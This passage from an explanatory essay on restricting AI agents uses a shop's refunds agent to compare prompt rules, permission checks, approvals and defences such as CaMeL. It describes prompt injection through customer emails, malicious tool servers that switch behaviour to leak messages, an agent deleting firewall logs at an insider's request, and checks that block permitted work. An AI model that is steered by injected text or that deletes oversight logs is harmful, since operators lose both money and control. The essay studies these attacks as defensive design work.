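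The testers worked in a practice environment and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Those who had reached 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing these requests, by default, with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company didn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the trial. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

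Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips checks. Adding a request for every conceivable risk may therefore result in fewer effective checks.

A supervisor who sees sixty refund claims a day may be no more attentive than the testers. The shop can find out by occasionally adding a false claim and checking whether the supervisor rejects it. If the supervisor approves most of the false claims, requiring approval adds delay without much protection.

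### Should breaking a rule be impossible?

Even a barrier with none of these practical drawbacks might be objectionable in principle. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich (2013) discusses government mandates that aim to make a crime practically impossible for everyone. His main example is a device, then under development, that would stop a car from starting if the driver had drunk more than the legal limit.

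Part of the objection is that making an action impossible also prevents justified disobedience. A driver may break the speed limit to get an injured person to hospital. Under ordinary law, a prosecutor can drop the case, or a court can accept that the driver had no better choice. A speed limiter prevents the driver from speeding before anyone can consider the reasons.

Making actions impossible can also stop people from challenging bad laws by breaking them. Virginia convicted Mildred and Richard Loving under its ban on interracial marriage, and their challenge led the US Supreme Court to strike down the ban in 1967. If nobody had been able to break that law, there would have been no convictions to challenge. Civil-rights protesters who held sit-ins, allegedly in breach of trespass laws, also needed to be able to disobey. Public trials give people an occasion to argue about a law. When a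 device removes the option to break it, people may not realise that the government is responsible.

In reply, Rich points out that nobody has a legal right to commit a crime. Prevention protects victims and keeps would-be offenders out of prison. It also applies to everyone equally, whereas police and prosecutors may be unfair in choosing whom to pursue. Rich even doubts that the alcohol device should have an emergency override. Real emergencies with no other driver available are very rare, and drunk people are poor judges of when to use an override. Without an override, a man whose wife is about to give birth has a reason to stay sober. Rich doesn't consider these arguments conclusive.

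The reply works best when a rule prevents serious harm, few people think it unjust, and a machine can measure the forbidden act. Drunk driving meets these conditions fairly well. Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* reports that Rich considers perfect prevention of most crimes too great a threat to individual freedom. He accepts it for strict-liability offences, in which the offender's state of mind doesn't matter.

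Much of the objection doesn't apply to the refunds agent. Rich excludes private security measures, such as a homeowner's locks, and the shop's limit is one of these. He also defends the freedom of citizens, which the shop doesn't restrict by limiting its own software. The objection is stronger when a government requires software to block something for everybody. In Rich's example, a compulsory internet filter against child pornography would also block some lawful speech before anyone could argue for it.

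The worry about hidden rules does apply to the shop, because its limit affects customers. If the payment service refuses large refunds, the shop can count the refused requests in the service's log and see whether the limit is too low. If the agent has no refund tool, there are no refused requests to count, and the shop may never learn how many customers deserved a refund but didn't get one. It can reduce this problem by telling customers about the limit and giving them a person to appeal to.

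An agent may also have a good reason to disobey, as the coding agents did when their instructions told them to write passwords into the code. But an attacker can invent such a reason. Rich notes that forcing a person to act generally intrudes more on their autonomy than preventing them from acting. A designer can apply this distinction by blocking forbidden actions but always letting the agent stop work and report its objection to a person.

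## Which rules should become missing permissions, and how?

The refunds agent's system prompt might contain twenty rules, from "no refund above 200 euros" to "be honest about product safety". The payment service can enforce the refund limit, but no software can enforce honesty. Software could check many rules in between, but the checks would also block some useful work, so the shop has to decide which rules are worth converting into missing permissions.

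### The argument against relying on obedience

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a blog post from Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues that organisations should enforce security with deterministic controls outside the agent. A deterministic control gives the same answer whenever it gets the same request. AWS advises against relying on the agent's own reasoning, its built-in guardrails or its prompt. A careful version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

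1. Attackers can subvert an agent's obedience.
2. Nobody can undo some of the harm that a disobedient agent might do.
3. A check outside the agent works whether or not the agent obeys.
4. Therefore, a designer should put such a check in front of any action that could do irreversible harm.

The prompt injection tests leave little doubt that attackers can get models to break their rules, but attackers can also find flaws in barriers. Newer models are harder to manipulate, and if a model one day disobeys less often than the payment service malfunctions, as might happen, the shop will have less reason to prefer the payment service's check. The shop could still use both, and it can fix a faulty check for every conversation at once, whereas it usually can't retrain the model.

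Some developers also want agents to rely on judgment. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants its models to have, generally favours good judgment over strict rules, because a capable model, like an experienced professional, can handle situations that no rule covers, and because training a model on a narrow rule can change its character in unintended ways. If Anthropic taught a model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, the model might come to put protecting itself from blame ahead of the user's needs.

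Anthropic accepts that clear rules make more sense when errors would do serious harm, when a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. A 5,000-euro payment to a stranger with a persuasive story plausibly meets all three conditions, so Anthropic and AWS may disagree less about this case than their general positions suggest. However, Anthropic trains its strictest rules, which it calls hard constraints, into the model, so they are prohibitions too. Its worry about narrow rules doesn't apply to a check in the payment service, because the check doesn't change the model's character.

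The premise about irreversible harm is true, but refusing an action can also do irreversible harm, as when a hospital's software keeps a doctor from an unconscious patient's record. Harm that the shop can undo may still be serious, because an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Designers may also overestimate what they can undo. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it.

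The most serious objection is that an outside check can block only what it can detect. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle gives her a slight shock, and the agent replies that this is normal. The agent has used only its permission to send messages, which it needs constantly, and no list of permissions has an entry for misleading advice. Bad judgment can also escape a check. An agent might refund 190 euros to every customer who shouts and nothing to those who ask politely, and every refund would be within the payment service's limit.

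*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) indicates how much a check on final actions could miss. It analysed the written policies of three simulated customer-service desks. Procedural requirements, such as identifying the customer or getting confirmation, made up 67.4 per cent of the airline's policy, 98.0 per cent of the telecoms company's and nearly all of the retailer's. Software can often check such a requirement when the agent proposes a change to an account. But 54.0 per cent of the telecoms requirements had to be met in a particular order. For example, the agent might have to diagnose a fault before telling the customer what to try, and this might involve no account change that a check could stop.

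The argument therefore supports using an outside check only to stop irreversible harm that the check can recognise, unless refusing the action would do comparable harm. The shop still depends on the model's training, clear instructions and people who read the logs to deal with bad advice and poor judgment.

### Official guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends using both kinds of restriction, with explicit "do-not-do" rules alongside hard limits that the agent can't override. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) issued this guidance jointly with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the two US agencies that announced it (NSA, 2026; CISA, 2026). The agencies also recommend least privilege and say that agents should never change their own permissions.

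One of the agencies' invented scenarios shows why a rule may not be enough. An organisation gives an agent write access across its devices' file systems so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, although the insider isn't one of the IT staff entitled to ask. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs.

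In another scenario, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling component the agent uses, exploits the outdated approvals and moves on to the billing and refund agents. Checking permissions on every request, as complete mediation requires, would have made this attack harder.

The agencies are more cautious than AWS and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which might exclude an agent that pays refunds. AWS expects organisations to give agents more freedom as they prove reliable, and it sells software for controlling them. In July, ASD (2026) added that oversight of agents may include ways to interrupt or halt them. The guidance includes no measured failure rates, so it is better evidence of what experienced defenders recommend than of how well their recommendations work.

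### Four ways to convert a rule

A designer can turn a rule into a missing permission by removing a tool, issuing a credential limited to one task, checking a request's arguments, or requiring a second party's approval.

Removing a tool suits actions that the agent never needs. If the agent has no reason to close customer accounts, the shop can delete the tool that closes them, as long as no other tool can do the same. The shop must also ensure that the remaining tools don't change. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a report on a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, warns that the provider of an approved tool can often change what the tool does without asking the user again. In one demonstration, a malicious tool server gave a harmless instruction at installation, switched to a harmful one after its second use, and then got an agent to reveal WhatsApp messages.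 As a defence, ASD's ACSC recommends allowing only listed versions of listed tools.

A credential limited to one task can replace a rule such as "look only at this customer's orders". When a customer opens a case, ordinary software could issue a credential that covers one order and expires when the case closes. NSA describes a case without such limits, in which users of a tool server for GitHub, a code-hosting service, gave its tools blanket access to their accounts. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy material from private repositories into public ones. In the shop, the issuing software should take the order number from the customer's login. If the agent supplied the number, an email containing injected instructions could make it request a credential for somebody else's order.

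A check on arguments examines the details of a request, such as the amount and the destination account. AWS offers a gateway between agents and tools that can inspect calls at this level. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, go further by also checking the context of each call. Their software reduces a proposed call and its context to a short list of facts, *r*, and applies a fixed set of policies, *P*:

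*V*(*r*, *P*) = allow or deny.

Some of the facts the policies use, such as whether the task includes this tool, come directly from structured records. Others, such as whether a bank account number came from an untrusted email, require a language model to read text. The same facts always produce the same decision, and before deployment a program searches the policies for cases that would violate stated safety requirements. But an attacker who misleads the model about the source of the account number could still get a payment through, because the policies would be applied to false information.

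These checks can also block legitimate work. Kang and colleagues ran GPT 5.4 on 50 simulated airline tasks. The agent had to refuse 24 forbidden changes and carry out 26 permitted ones. The table shows how often it handled each kind correctly, averaged over four attempts.

| Safeguard | Forbidden changes | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Fixed code checks each change (ToolGuard) | 96.9% | 21.2% |
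| A language model checks each change (PolicyGuard) | 100.0% | 44.2% |
| A language model tracks the whole procedure (PolicyGuide) | 97.9% | 58.7% |

The fixed checks stopped more forbidden changes but halved the agent's success with permitted ones. But when Kang and colleagues counted only tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts, its success with permitted changes was 19.2 per cent with or without the checks. These results come from one set of checks on one small group of tasks.

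PolicyGuide, the researchers' own system, had the lowest attack success rate in tests with manipulative simulated users. It works mainly by reminding the agent of the next step. It intercepts the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but if the agent ignores the reminder and immediately tries again, the change goes through, so PolicyGuide is still a prohibition.

Requiring approval suits actions that are sometimes right but too risky for the agent to take alone. According to ASD's ACSC, designers or operators should decide which actions need approval and never leave this to the agent. Otherwise, an injection could convince the agent that a payment didn't need approval. Each approval should also cover one exact payment. If a supervisor approved "a refund for order 4417" and the agent filled in the amount afterwards, the approval wouldn't limit the amount. AWS recommends reserving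 approval for high-consequence actions to limit approval fatigue.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, combines several of these methods to protect agents that read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it separates planning from reading. Suppose a shop employee, whose requests the system trusts, asks it to refund order 4417 by the amount in the customer's latest email and then notify him. CaMeL might handle the request as follows:

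1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but not the email, and writes a short program:

```
email  = latest_email(order=4417)
amount = extract(email, "refund requested")
refund(order=4417, amount=amount)
notify(order=4417, text="We have sent your refund.")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. At the second line, the interpreter gives the email to a separate "quarantined" model that has no tools. The model answers "350", and the interpreter stores this as the amount.
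4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin. The order number came from the employee and the amount from the email. Anything calculated from the amount inherits its tag. (CaMeL's developers call these tags "capabilities", but they are labels rather than tickets that grant access.)
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the shop's policies to the values and their tags. One policy might require that the order number come from the employee and that an amount taken from an email be no more than 200 euros. This refund therefore fails.

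If the email also contains the sentence "refund my other three orders too", the program won't refund them, because it has no line for those orders. The sentence may completely mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong value. CaMeL's main achievement is that an injection can't add steps to the plan, however persuasive it is.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing agents, expresses the guarantee in terms close to noninterference. Changing untrusted data can't affect any value the system labels as trusted. In its worked example, an agent takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email and sends a message there. The policy requires a trusted subject and body, so an injection can't alter either, but it doesn't restrict the address, which remains untrusted. An attacker who changed the address could presumably send the intended message to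 someone else. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to several cooperating agents, so that an injection in a database stays untrusted when one agent passes it to another.

The main drawback is that the planning model has to write the program before anyone has read the email. If the customer writes that the courier left his machine with a neighbour, the sensible next step is to contact the courier, but the program doesn't include it. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to fixed plans. Their system lets the agent change its plan and checks each call, which is more flexible but requires a language model to infer where values came from.

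Writing the program can also be too hard for a small model. *CapLite* (2026) describes a task with no attack in which CaMeL, using one small model, made 30 model calls without running any tools. With another small model, the planning model returned no program. CapLite, a rival defence designed for small models, completed the task with four calls on each model. In a banking task with an attack, CaMeL stopped with an empty answer. CapLite's developers chose these cases, so they show how CaMeL can fail but not how often it does.

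CaMeL's approach may also be hard to transfer to agents that type shell commands, because a shell command can do almost anything and is therefore harder to check against a policy than a call to `refund`. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a gate based on CaMeL's principle with such an agent and found no measurable improvement in security. The gate left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, so the result isn't evidence against the full system.

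Even a perfect implementation would leave the shop with several problems. An email can contain a false amount within the limit, such as 199 euros for a machine that cost 90. Policies run during the task, so they may stop a program halfway. If the program above had notified the customer first, he would have received a message about a refund that never came. *CaMeLoT* aims to catch such problems by verifying programs before they run.

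CaMeL also needs a trusted request. In the example, an employee wrote that request, but customers write directly to the refunds agent, and any of them may be a fraudster. The shop would have to base the program on its own refund procedure and treat everything a customer writes as untrusted data.

### Four tests for an action

ASD's ACSC recommends sorting an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. To choose between a rule and a missing permission, a designer can ask four questions about each action.

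A rule can become a missing permission only if the enforcement point can recognise when it is being broken. The payment service can compare an amount with 200 but can't tell whether a customer is lying. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file in which websites set rules for visiting agents, such as posting at most ten times an hour or asking a human before following a link. A site that can identify an agent can count its posts and block the eleventh in an hour. It can't see whether a human approved a click, so the approval rule stays a prohibition. Such prohibitions are still useful because, if cooperative agents follow them, the site can concentrate on blocking the others.

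If the task never needs an action, the shop loses almost nothing by withholding the permission. If the task needs the action only occasionally, the shop can require approval. If the agent needs it every hour, the shop can allow it up to a limit.

**Can the shop undo the harm?** If so, it may prefer to allow the action and check later, provided that somebody does check and a cap limits how much harm can build up in the meantime.

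If an agent can lift a limit itself, the limit is only a prohibition. If the agent can persuade someone else to lift the limit, the protection depends on that person. AWS suggests relaxing limits for one type of operation at a time, after comparing the agent's recommendations with what people decided and what happened. But AWS expects some limits to remain for the foreseeable future, however reliable the agent becomes, because the possible consequences are unacceptable.

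Applied to eight actions of the refunds agent, the tests give these results:

| Action | Can a check recognise it? | Does the task need it? | Can the shop undo the harm? | Who can lift the limit? | Suitable restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to 200 euros to the original card | Yes, by amount and card | Every day | Rarely, but each loss is small | Shop owner | Permission with a cap per order and per day |
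| Refund more than 200 euros | Yes, by the order's total | Sometimes | Rarely | Supervisor, for one payment | Approval with the supervisor's own credential |
| Send a refund to a new bank account | Yes, by comparing accounts | When a card has expired | Rarely | Supervisor, after contacting the customer | Approval of the exact account and amount |
| Give 30 euros of store credit | Yes, but not whether the customer deserves it | Often | Yes, until the customer spends it | Shop owner | Permission with a daily cap, a written rule and a weekly review |
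| Read another customer's order | Yes, by order number | No | No, once the agent has disclosed it | Software that issues credentials | Credential for one order |
| Change the refund limit | Yes | No | The setting, but not the payments | Shop owner, after a delay | No permission |
| Delete log entries | Yes | No | Only from a separate copy | Two administrators together | No permission |
| Tell a customer that a faulty kettle is safe | No | It needs to give advice, but not this advice | Not if someone gets hurt | Nobody, as there is no technical limit | Prohibition, with human review of messages about electrical faults |

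A designer can choose to leave part of a rule as a prohibition, as with store credit. No check can establish whether a disappointed customer deserves 30 euros, but the shop can cap the total credit issued each day and cancel unspent credit. The agent can then use its judgment without being able to cause a large loss.

The kettle case is harder because software can't recognise the harmful sentence, though it may recognise a broader category that contains it. The shop's order records show which products are electrical, so the software could hold every message about a faulty electrical product until an employee has read it. This would delay many harmless replies, and the employee might still miss a harmful one. The shop could also give the agent approved safety notices to send, but the agent could still choose the wrong one.

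The answers can change when the shop changes something else. For example, if it adds a tool that converts store credit into cash, it can no longer rely on cancellation to undo a mistaken credit, and it should reconsider that row.

### How often two restrictions fail together

The agencies recommend overlapping layers of security so that no single failure compromises the whole system. Suppose a fraudster's email persuades the agent to request a large refund in 1 case out of 100. A language model at the enforcement point judges the same emails and also fails in 1 case out of 100. If *A* is the agent's failure and *B* is the judge's, then

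P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*).

If the failures are independent, the agent's failure makes the judge no more likely to fail, so P(*B* given *A*) is still 1 in 100 and both fail in 1 case out of 10,000. But an email that deceives the agent may well deceive the judge too. If the judge approves half of the requests that result from successful deceptions, both fail in 1 case out of 200, 50 times as often. If it approves all of them, it adds no protection against them.

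The same problem limits the benefit of adding more layers. Let *c* be the chance that a common cause defeats every layer at once, and *q* the chance that a given layer fails when there is no common cause. With *n* layers, the chance that all of them fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ.

Suppose each layer still fails in 1 in 100 cases overall, but the common cause occurs in 1 in 1,000. Then *q* is about 0.009. Two layers fail together in about 1 in 925 cases, and three in about 1 in 999. If the layers were independent, the figures would be 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The third layer hardly helps, so the shop would do better to remove the common cause.

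Several things can make restrictions fail together:

- **They read the same text.** The agent, the judge and a human supervisor may all believe the same invented story.
- **They use similar models.** Kang and colleagues paired each agent with a checking model from the same family, and the two may share blind spots.
- **They depend on the same service or account.** OpenAI's sandboxes all relied on one package service. In the shop, one stolen administrator's password might open the settings of both the judge and the payment service.
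- **They contain the same mistake.** If the person who wrote the rule and the check forgot about gift vouchers, neither restricts them.
- **Each relies on the other.** A supervisor may approve requests quickly because she thinks the payment service checks the amount, while its developers have removed that check because a supervisor approves each request.

An attacker also looks for requests that pass every layer, so two layers that fail independently on ordinary emails may fail together under attack.

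A rule in the prompt and a fixed check on the amount make a better pair than two language models, because the payment service never reads what the customer writes. The rule and the check aren't fully independent either, since an agent subverted by an attacker is more likely to search for a flaw in the payment service than an agent that obeys the rule.

The shop can estimate the dependence by collecting 50 test requests that deceived the agent and sending them straight to the next layer in a test copy of the system. If the judge approves 25 of them, P(*B* given *A*) is about one half, even if the judge approves only 1 in 100 of all fraudulent requests. If the fixed check works, it rejects every one of the 50 that asks for more than 200 euros.
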